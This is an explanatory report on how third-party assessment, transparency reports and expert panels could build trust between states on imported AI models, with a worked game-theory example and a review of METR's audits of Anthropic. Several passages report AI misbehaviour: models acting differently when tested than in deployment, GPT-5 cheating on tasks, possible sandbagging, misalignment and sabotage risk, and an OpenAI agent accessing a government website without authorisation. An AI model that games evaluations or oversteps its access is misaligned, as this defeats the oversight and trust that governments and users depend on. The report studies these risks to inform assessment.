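# Third-party assessment, transparency reports and expert panels as ways to build trust between states on AI

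## What governments need to know about AI developed elsewhere

Most governments depend on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that companies in other countries have built under those countries' laws. Trust between states on AI is the confidence that one government can reasonably place in those systems, in the foreign authorities that supervise their makers, and in what other governments have promised about them. Diplomats and researchers look to three mechanisms to support that confidence. Third-party assessment is an examination of a company's model or practices by a body that is neither the company nor its customer. A transparency report is a company's or state's published account of its own practices, tests and incidents. An expert panel is a group of specialists who assess the evidence for governments, either in a personal capacity or as nominees.

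### Frontier models and who builds them

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to turn an input, such as a question or a scan, into an output. General-purpose models can take on many different tasks, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of pledges by 16 companies, similarly describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can fall behind the frontier within months while the hospitals that bought it continue to use it. In 2024 Courtney Lang of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observed that specialists had no agreed way to tell a "frontier" model from an "advanced" or a "general-purpose" one.

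A model's developer is the company or institution that trains it and decides on its release. Few developers work at the frontier, partly because of the expense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models. These figures probably overstate how far frontier development has spread, since a model can count as notable for having a million monthly users or for costing more than $1 million to train. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China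 15%. The panel concluded that most other states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

How much a foreign government can find out for itself depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's responses, officials anywhere can run the model on their own machines, test it for as long as they like, and keep it even if relations between the two countries worsen. But the United Nations panel noted that anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither see nor stop the misuse. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well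 on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government that wants the newest capabilities therefore has to deal with a company, and often with the company's home state as well.

### Evaluations, red teaming and safety institutes

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which testers can score one model against another. Others test for a particular danger, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. In red teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and search for prompts that get around the safeguards. Unlike testers using a fixed benchmark, they can change tactics as they learn how the model responds.

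The result of red teaming depends a good deal on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they get and whether the model can use tools. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. A foreign official who reads that a model "passed red teaming" learns little without also knowing who attacked it and what access they had.

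Test results can also be a poor guide to ordinary use. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment and may behave differently in the two. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models further to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

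A developer knows what data went into its model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. It keeps much of this to itself, sometimes for good reasons such as security. The United Nations panel added that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures.

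Governments set up AI safety institutes to narrow that gap. These public bodies test advanced models and study their risks, though some use "security" or another word in their names. Britain opened its institute in November 2023. Ten such bodies, including those of the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, now belong to an international network, but China has no member. The British institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network has completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. Much of the guidance is about making results comparable. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings consistent, and draw out a model's best performance so that a low score is not the result of poor testing.

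An institute does not have to be a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The institute relies on developers' goodwill.

### Voluntary promises and binding rules, 2023 to 2026

AI diplomacy has so far produced mostly voluntary commitments. Those who make them can revise or drop them with some damage to their reputation, whereas an authority can demand compliance with a legal duty and penalise a refusal.

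Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the second day, records a testing plan among ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part in that session. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed on their territory, before and after release. They also planned to share the outcomes with other countries where a model would be in use, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that until then only the developers had tested new models, and that they should not "mark their own homework".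 The countries at Bletchley also backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

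The Seoul summit of May 2024 drew more detailed pledges from the companies. The 16 signatories on the UK government's list included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluators "as appropriate". Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

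In the Seoul text, the companies agreed to share details too sensitive for publication with "trusted actors", including their home governments. AGORA's copy defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. The text does not name the governments of countries that only import and use the model, which might qualify as trusted actors if the company decides to treat them that way.

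Also at Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), from which the network of institutes grew. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process later added a reporting framework through which developers publish how they manage risk. In 2025, the UN General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel, which published its preliminary report in July 2026. Twenty-two political leaders called for mandatory testing and independent evaluation of frontier models in September 2026, as the Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

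Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 the European Union's AI Act, a South Korean framework law and California's Senate Bill 53 had each made some safety or transparency practices legal requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between voluntary and binding rules, because a company may decline to sign it but must still meet the duties in the Act.

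A legal duty of this kind would solve only part of an importing country's problem, because a government can forbid the sale of an untested model at home but cannot order another state to give its testers access. In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from foreign testers until American authorities had judged the models secure, according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain regained access in October after lobbying Washington. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

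### Three questions about one imported model

Suppose a company in country A builds a model, and hospitals in country B use it to summarise patients' records and suggest treatments. B's power company also uses it as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to forecast demand and prepare instructions for the grid. B's government may want to know whether the model is safe enough for these uses, whether A's authorities oversee the developer properly, and whether A is keeping a promise it made to B. Good evidence on one of these questions can be almost useless for answering another, though people tend to describe all three as matters of "trust".

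Whether the model is safe enough depends on the version and the setting in which it is used. For the hospitals, B needs tests on records like its own, in its own languages, and with the same software and staff that its hospitals use. A's benchmark scores are not enough. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers, and the United Nations panel reported that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. For the grid, B needs people who understand power systems to try to mislead the agent, and engineers to work out what happens if it gives a wrong instruction at peak load. B also has to assess the two uses together, since one flaw in the model could disrupt hospitals and electricity on the same day. Some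 of this evidence no longer applies once the developer updates the model. A can report how often the model fails, but B has to decide what failure rate to accept in an intensive care ward.

To judge whether A's oversight is sound, B would look at whether A's authorities have legal powers, money and skilled staff, whether they publish what they find, and whether they have ever delayed a release. For example, the American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*. It also has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. These facts affect how much weight a foreign government should give to an American finding that a model is safe, and whether that government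 will get to read the finding at all. They do not show that any American model is unsafe.

B has a stake in how A supervises the companies that run AI models, even if B has bought nothing from them, because those models can still harm it. Narayan cited a case in Australia in which an OpenAI agent accessed information on a government website without authorisation, as The Tribune reported in *Build machines that serve us*. Tests that a hospital runs on the products it buys would not have caught this.

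Whether state B can tell if state A is keeping a promise depends first on what A promised. Under the Bletchley plan to share test results with countries where a model is in use, B can log what arrives and when. If nothing arrives, A may have run no tests, or it may have run them and judged that it could not share the results safely, which the wording allows. B cannot tell which happened, so it could hardly show a breach. The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026, whose text appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, also mixes commitments that are easy to check with ones that are not. It provides for regular exchanges on evaluation methods, which either side can check against a calendar, and for "exploring" coordinated evaluations, where it would be hard to show that either side had failed.

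A promise not to do something is even harder to check. If A promised not to use its model to search B's grid for weaknesses, B could not learn whether A was complying from a flawless safety test of the hospital system or from a well-funded regulator in A's capital. B would need verification, which means checking whether a party keeps a commitment without relying on that party's word.

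## How evidence can create trust between states

When a government cannot verify another's promise, it has to judge how likely the other side is to keep it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defined trust narrowly, as the "belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation" (*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, 2005, quoted in Wheeler 2008). In AI, cooperation often means restraint. Two countries might each hold back a powerful model until they have tested it, or keep their AI agents out of each other's power grids. Country A trusts country B to the extent that A believes B prefers mutual restraint to exploiting A's restraint.

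Robbins (2016, *Sociology Compass*) defines trust as a belief about another person's trustworthiness in a particular matter when the outcome is unknown. Trust in this sense comes in degrees and concerns one matter at a time. The British government could be almost certain that the United States will not attack Britain's power grid and still doubt that the US government will keep giving British testers early access to new models.

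Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, thinks that theories like Kydd's leave something out. Trust requires people who are prepared to pass up a profitable chance to exploit someone, which a pure egoist can never do. Kydd avoids this problem by assuming that some states do not want to exploit others, but that explains little about a state that is tempted and holds back. Kydd's narrower definition of trust is probably still more useful to a government weighing evidence, because tests and inspections can reveal something about what another state is doing, and so about what it wants, but hardly anything about how it would handle temptation.

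### Trustworthiness, reliance and public opinion

Trust is state A's attitude toward state B, while trustworthiness is a fact about B, so A can trust B too much as well as too little. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in the Holberg Prize's interview *What ought we do?*, says trustworthiness matters more than trust, which is a response to it. O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing for the British Academy, gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who conned hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. More trust would not have helped his clients. O'Neill thinks the proper aim is "well placed trust and well placed mistrust", and placing either well means judging whether the other party is honest, competent and reliable. A foreign regulator, for example, can be honest but lack the staff to notice that a developer has broken the rules.

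People can rely on something without trusting it. O'Neill (2002) observes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from lectures for the BBC, that people who seriously distrust their tap water boil it or buy bottles. When people have alternatives, their behaviour shows whom they trust, but when they have none it is poor evidence either way. Many governments have no alternatives when it comes to frontier models. If B's hospitals use A's model because nobody else sells one as good, that gives A very little evidence of what B thinks of it.

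Public trust in AI products does not establish trust between governments. Millions of people in state B may use a chatbot from state A while B's security officials suspect A of planning to attack their power grid. Polls are a rough guide even to the public's view because, as O'Neill points out, people trust a doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack, and a general poll question hides that difference.

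### Restraint, racing and what one country believes about another

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to hold back a new model for testing (restraint) or release it at once (racing), and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The table shows one country's payoffs on an invented scale, where higher is better.

| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
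| This country restrains | 3 | −2 |
| This country races | 2 | 0 |

This country does best when both countries show restraint, so it is trustworthy in Kydd's sense. An untrustworthy country would gain more by racing against a restrained rival than by also showing restraint. Its payoff for racing against a restrained rival might be 4 instead of 2, and it would then race whatever it expected the other to do.

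Let *p* be the probability that the other country is trustworthy, and assume for the moment that trustworthy countries restrain and untrustworthy ones race. On average, restraint is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, and racing is worth 2*p*. Restraint is therefore better only if 5*p* − 2 > 2*p*, which means that *p* must be above 2/3. A government that puts *p* at 1/2 will race, even though it would much prefer that neither country did. If the other government is just as trustworthy and just as unsure, it will race too, and each will get 0 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had restrained.

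Suppose an outside assessor now examines the other country's developers and gives them a clean result. Assume that trustworthy countries comply with the testing rules and untrustworthy ones do not. Suppose too that 90% of compliant countries would get a clean result, as would 30% of non-compliant ones, because assessors miss things. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability that the other country is trustworthy rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75, which is above 2/3. Restraint is now worth 1.75 on average, compared with 1.5 for racing.

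Suppose instead that the other country had written its own report describing full compliance, and that 90% of compliant countries and 80% of non-compliant ones would publish such a report. The same formula gives a probability of compliance of only about 0.53, so the first country still races. Every line of the report may be true, but it changes little because a non-compliant country would very probably have published a similar one.

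At a belief of 1/2, the odds that the other country is trustworthy are 1 to 1, and restraint requires odds better than 2 to 1. The clean assessment multiplies the odds by 90/30, or 3, while the self-written report multiplies them by 90/80, or 1.125. Six such reports would be just enough if they were independent, but reports by the same author are not. A more suspicious government that starts at a belief of 1/3 reaches only 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, after the clean assessment, so it keeps racing.

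Evidence can also reduce trust. If the other country fails the assessment, the belief drops from 1/2 to 1/8. If it declines to publish a report, the belief drops to 1/3, a much bigger change than publication would have made. This is a reason to expect every country to publish, even if most reports are bland.

These percentages are invented, and a real government would have to estimate them, which is much of the difficulty. The example also assumes that a trustworthy country will show restraint, but it will do so only if it is confident enough about its rival. Both countries therefore need evidence about each other, and each needs some idea of what the other now believes. If only A reads a favourable assessment of B, the assessment does nothing to assure B that A is less worried. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three ways in which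 imperfect information can lead to conflict. A state may be unsure of its adversary's preferences or capabilities, it may observe the adversary's actions imperfectly, or it may be unsure what the adversary believes.

### Kydd on costly signals

Kydd's work helps explain why only some evidence separates trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones. It addresses the security dilemma, in which states that mean no harm arm against each other out of fear. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced this dilemma to the lack of an international sovereign, which makes it hard even for states content with the status quo to reach their goals. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. They do this through costly signals, which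 are acts that a trustworthy state will take but an untrustworthy one would lose too much by copying. Kydd discussed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts at reassurance at the end of the Cold War in these terms. Cutting an army is a typical costly signal, because a state that plans to invade its neighbours gives up much more by doing so than one that does not.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the model. Two states interact over two rounds, and in each round they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. Either may be benign or hostile, and each knows only its own type. Both types lose equally if they cooperate and the other side cheats, but only a hostile state gains by cheating, so only a hostile state gives up an opportunity it wants when it cooperates. How much the first round reveals depends on its stakes. If the stakes are very low,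 hostile states cooperate too, hoping to cheat later when more is at stake. If they are very high, even benign states are afraid to cooperate. At stakes between these extremes, benign states cooperate and hostile ones do not, so each side learns the other's type. Kydd argued that this middle range exists however little the two states trust each other at the start, although deeper distrust requires lower stakes in the first round.

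Offensive realists, scholars who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that real states ever find this middle range. Yoder and Haynes tested the question at Purdue University, where 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, played the game for money, producing 8,046 observations. The experimenters told players the chance that a partner was benign (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) and varied the first-round stakes from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes. As Kydd's model predicts, benign pairs cooperated most at intermediate stakes. A cooperative first move was also better evidence that a player was benign when it was riskier. Benign players made fewer than 60% of these moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest.

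The effects were much smaller than the model predicts. It predicts that benign pairs would cooperate fully in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. But when players began with only a 1/3 chance that their partner was benign, benign pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. These results may not carry over to diplomacy, because the players were students playing for a dollar and, unlike diplomats, could not talk to each other. But the players also knew the exact odds and payoffs, which no government does, so it would be rash to expect states that start from deep distrust to do better.

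Much of recent AI diplomacy looks like weak evidence of good intentions by this standard. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A state that meant to race would have little reason to avoid such talks. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Unless the other side can check, an insincere leader could agree to that as easily as a sincere one. Opening a model to foreign testers is a better signal. In the worked example, a non-compliant country that agreed to an assessment would expect to fail it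 70% of the time, so agreeing is some evidence that a country is compliant, even before the results come in.

Easy deals in other fields have the same weakness. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments might build mutual trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade. Such a deal may well improve the mood, but because both countries gain from it at once, it provides little evidence of whether either would exploit the other's restraint on AI. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a related tension between getting another state to cooperate now and building trust for the long term. If state A promptly rewards every cooperative act and punishes every hostile one, an untrustworthy state B has good reason to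 behave well for the time being, so A learns less about whether B can be trusted.

### O'Neill on transparency

Publishing as much as possible may not be the best way for states to build trust. The best-known argument against doing so comes from O'Neill's lectures on trust, which were about British hospitals, schools and other public services. O'Neill argues that deception damages trust, and that transparency removes secrecy without preventing deception, because people can also deceive others in public. O'Neill notes that families and doctors keep many things confidential without losing trust.

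Publication can even make people less honest. People who know that outsiders will read everything they write may "massage the truth", and O'Neill gives the example of head teachers who write bland, uninformative references. In the worked example, this makes it easier for the non-compliant country to publish a respectable report. It also makes the compliant country's report less convincing, because its officials leave out the awkward incidents that would have made it credible. The two reports end up looking similar, so the reader's belief hardly changes.

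Publishing more material does not help much either. Large amounts of unsorted material can leave readers more confused, unless they already trust whoever sorts it for them. O'Neill says that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source, check it, and go back with questions. Reading more copies of the same newspaper does not help them check what it says. On this view, one safety claim that foreign engineers can test does more to build trust than a long report that they can only read.

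The argument needs some adjusting before it applies to governments. In their briefing, O'Neill and Bardrick object that people with less time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess published material. A government with its own AI safety institute is much better able to do this than a hospital patient, though a small importing country with no such body may not be. They also accept that transparency gives institutions some incentive to meet the standards expected of them. O'Neill's observation that distrust grew as openness advanced is weaker than it looks, because she also argues in her lectures that polls are poor evidence of whether people trust less. The observation is mainly useful as a reply to reformers who promised that openness would restore trust.

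O'Neill's reasoning also raises a difficulty for outside assessment, because someone has to decide whether the auditors are trustworthy. An assessor can remove B's need to trust A's developer directly, but B then has to trust the assessor. O'Neill accepts that this chain of trust never quite ends, and adds that people with proof do not need trust.

### The premises behind the three mechanisms

The case for third-party assessment, transparency reports and expert panels as sources of trust between states rests on eight claims.

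1. States that would accept mutual restraint hold back because they lack evidence about one another.
2. Assessors can find the truth about a model or a developer's practices, so that compliant parties pass much more often than non-compliant ones.
3. Assessors report what they find, even when the finding would displease whoever pays them or gives them access.
4. Published reports are informative, because a party with something to hide could not easily publish the same thing.
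5. Revealing the evidence costs a state less than it gains in trust, even though an inspection that shows compliance may also expose secrets, a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed.
6. Governments accept the members of expert panels as impartial.
7. Authorities in one legal system accept evidence that assessors have produced under another.
8. Governments act on the evidence, so that a change in belief leads to a change in policy.

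If states hold back for some reason other than missing evidence, even excellent assessors and candid reports will not bring about restraint.

### Missing evidence and opposed interests

A lack of evidence can be what prevents two states from reaching an agreement only if there is one that both would prefer to none. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, Larson (1997) calls the failure to reach such an agreement a missed opportunity, and asks whether the United States and the Soviet Union missed such opportunities to limit their arms race.

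The United States and China are the hardest and most important case for AI. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) name mutual distrust as the obstacle, and the history of the talks gives them some support. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, citing people present, that when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, so suspicion did not stop them from reaching at least one agreement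 that both preferred to none.

The Korea Times opinion article *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that each side should try to learn what the other fears and how it is responding, rather than try to trust the other or strike a grand bargain. Chinese developers could report more. The article cites the research group Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading developers of general-purpose models had reported safety evaluation results with any release in the past year. The incident channel that the US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up is also meant to supply missing facts. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover events such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick message could keep the affected country from mistaking such an accident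 for a deliberate attack, even if neither side trusts the other more.

But some of the conflict comes from what the two countries want. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent said that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*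 (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Chinese officials who suspect that Washington wants to keep China behind therefore have some basis for the suspicion, and safety reports will not remove it.

The more a country gains from racing against a restrained rival, the more evidence it needs before it will choose restraint. In the worked example, the payoff for racing against a restrained rival, *w*, was 2. Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above 2/(5 − *w*). If *w* rises from 2 to 2.5, the required belief rises from 2/3 to 0.8, and the clean assessment that produced a belief of 0.75 is no longer enough. If *w* is 3 or more, no evidence can make restraint the better choice. When *w* is between 2 and 3, there is still an agreement that both countries would prefer, but the confidence they need to reach it increases with *w*.

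AI may raise *w*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an early lead could speed up further AI development, shift the balance of power and tempt states into rushed or pre-emptive action. States would then want assurances that nobody's AI programme threatens their security, at the very time when a lead is most tempting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to "trample" them. It concludes that commitments could work well if the rivals are still uncertain, which it considers more realistic, but would be hard to make credible if they are already convinced of the worst. Like the Purdue experiment, this suggests that evidence has the most effect on states that are undecided about each other.

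Evidence can also change how dangerous states think the race itself is. In the spring of 2026 Washington and Beijing began exploring a return to talks, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the move was prompted by shared alarm over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic. Both governments had learned something about the danger without learning that the other was more trustworthy. If mutual racing in the worked example is worth −1 instead of 0, restraint becomes the better choice once *p* is above 1/2, so a state needs less trust to choose it. An assessor or expert panel that established a common danger could make restraint more likely in the same way.

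Friendly countries have fewer opposed interests, so missing evidence is often the more plausible obstacle to trust between them. B's government and A's developer both want the hospital model to work, and B may be holding back only because it has not seen good tests. Even allies can want different things, though, as when the US government cut off British testers' access to new models.

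## What a third-party assessment can establish

In the worked example, a clean assessment persuaded a cautious country to show restraint because most non-compliant countries would have failed it. The case for outside assessment therefore depends on how often assessors detect a problem, which varies greatly with what they are trying to establish.

### Who assesses, and what they conclude

ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines terms for checking whether products and organisations meet requirements, classifies assessments by who carries them out. A test by state A's developer of its own model is a first-party assessment. If state B's hospitals test the model before buying it, that is a second-party assessment, because they have an interest in using it. A third party is neither the developer nor a customer. A government institute can count as a third party even when another ministry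 buys from the developer, which is one reason to ask who appoints and pays an assessor.

Assessors also reach different kinds of conclusion. An evaluation produces a measurement, for example that the model left a serious allergy out of 12 patient summaries in 10,000, but doesn't determine whether 12 is too many. An inspection checks a particular thing at a particular time, for example whether the copy of the model running in one hospital is the version the developer tested. An audit compares claims or practices with stated criteria, and might conclude that the developer followed its own incident procedure in all but two cases last year. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets stated requirements, usually for a limited period, so that other people can rely on it without repeating the work. A foreign official who treats a good benchmark score as a certificate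 is assuming that somebody set a standard and that the score meets it.

### From a claim to a published report

An assessor needs a claim precise enough to be tested and found false. "The hospital model is safe" is too vague to test, but an assessor can check whether the model omits a serious allergy from fewer than one summary in 10,000. Claims about catastrophic risk are harder to state precisely. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A reviewer can accept some of these claims and reject others.

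The assessor and the developer then settle the scope, which is the versions, uses, dangers and period the assessment will cover. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over one month. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses frontier models and their developers. B's government could learn something from the report about how these companies control their own agents, but very little about how their products behave in a hospital.

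Once the developer has granted access, the assessor can design the tests, and small design choices can change the results. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that scores can shift when testers swap open questions for multiple choice or rearrange the answer options, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A test can also reward the wrong behaviour. If it counts refusals, a model can score well by refusing every question about suicide, even though this fails people in crisis. People often draw harmful information out of a model gradually, which single-message tests miss. Anthropic recommends that testers check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and record their settings so that others can repeat the work.

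Someone then has to interpret the results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though that confidence depends on OpenAI's honesty.

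An exchange between the reviewer and the developer before publication can change the developer's own case. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. In May 2026, METR published both the original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes that Anthropic had yet to make to the public report.

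When a model changes, much of its assessment has to be redone. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Chance could easily produce that difference in so few attempts, but the later checkpoint also completed an industrial-control simulation that no earlier model had completed.

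### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the assessor can do | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | Try ordinary requests and attacks | What users can get the model to do at that date |
| Queries without the safeguards | Measure the underlying abilities, and read the model's written reasoning if the developer provides it | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
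| Model internals | Retrain the model to draw out hidden abilities, and study its internal activity | Whether its outward behaviour is likely to be misleading |
| Staff, internal documents and logs | Compare the developer's public account with its records | Whether the developer does what it claims to do |

Extensive access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. B's testers could download an open-weight model and study its internals for years without learning whether the developer had ignored warnings from its own staff. Likewise, a reviewer who sees every internal memo may never try to break the model's safeguards. The better assessments combine sources. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it used both its own measurements of the model and non-public evidence from the company.

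In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but objected that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. Krell offered no evidence about METR's work in particular, but the concern about volume is hard to dismiss. Researchers with this much access have as much to read as an employee does, and they may miss problems in the material they do not get to.

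### Assurance levels and the European rule

The phrase "independently assessed" does not convey any of these differences. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has proposed a scale that would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with restricted access, roughly what outside evaluators do now. At levels 2 and 3, auditors have more access, spend more time and rely less on what the company chooses to show them. At level 4, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. AVERI considers this level strong enough to support a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as the near-term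 goal for the most advanced of them.

For the hospital model, level 1 or 2 may well be enough, because A's developer also wants the product to work. A state that suspects a rival of cheating needs an assessment much closer to level 4, which no assessor yet offers. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

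Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none who were qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions.

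These exceptions are reasonable in a field with few qualified assessors, but the company itself is the first to judge whether one applies. A government outside the European Union therefore cannot infer from a developer's presence on the list of signatories that an outsider tested the model its hospitals use.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is probably the best public example of how access affects what an assessor concludes. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out.

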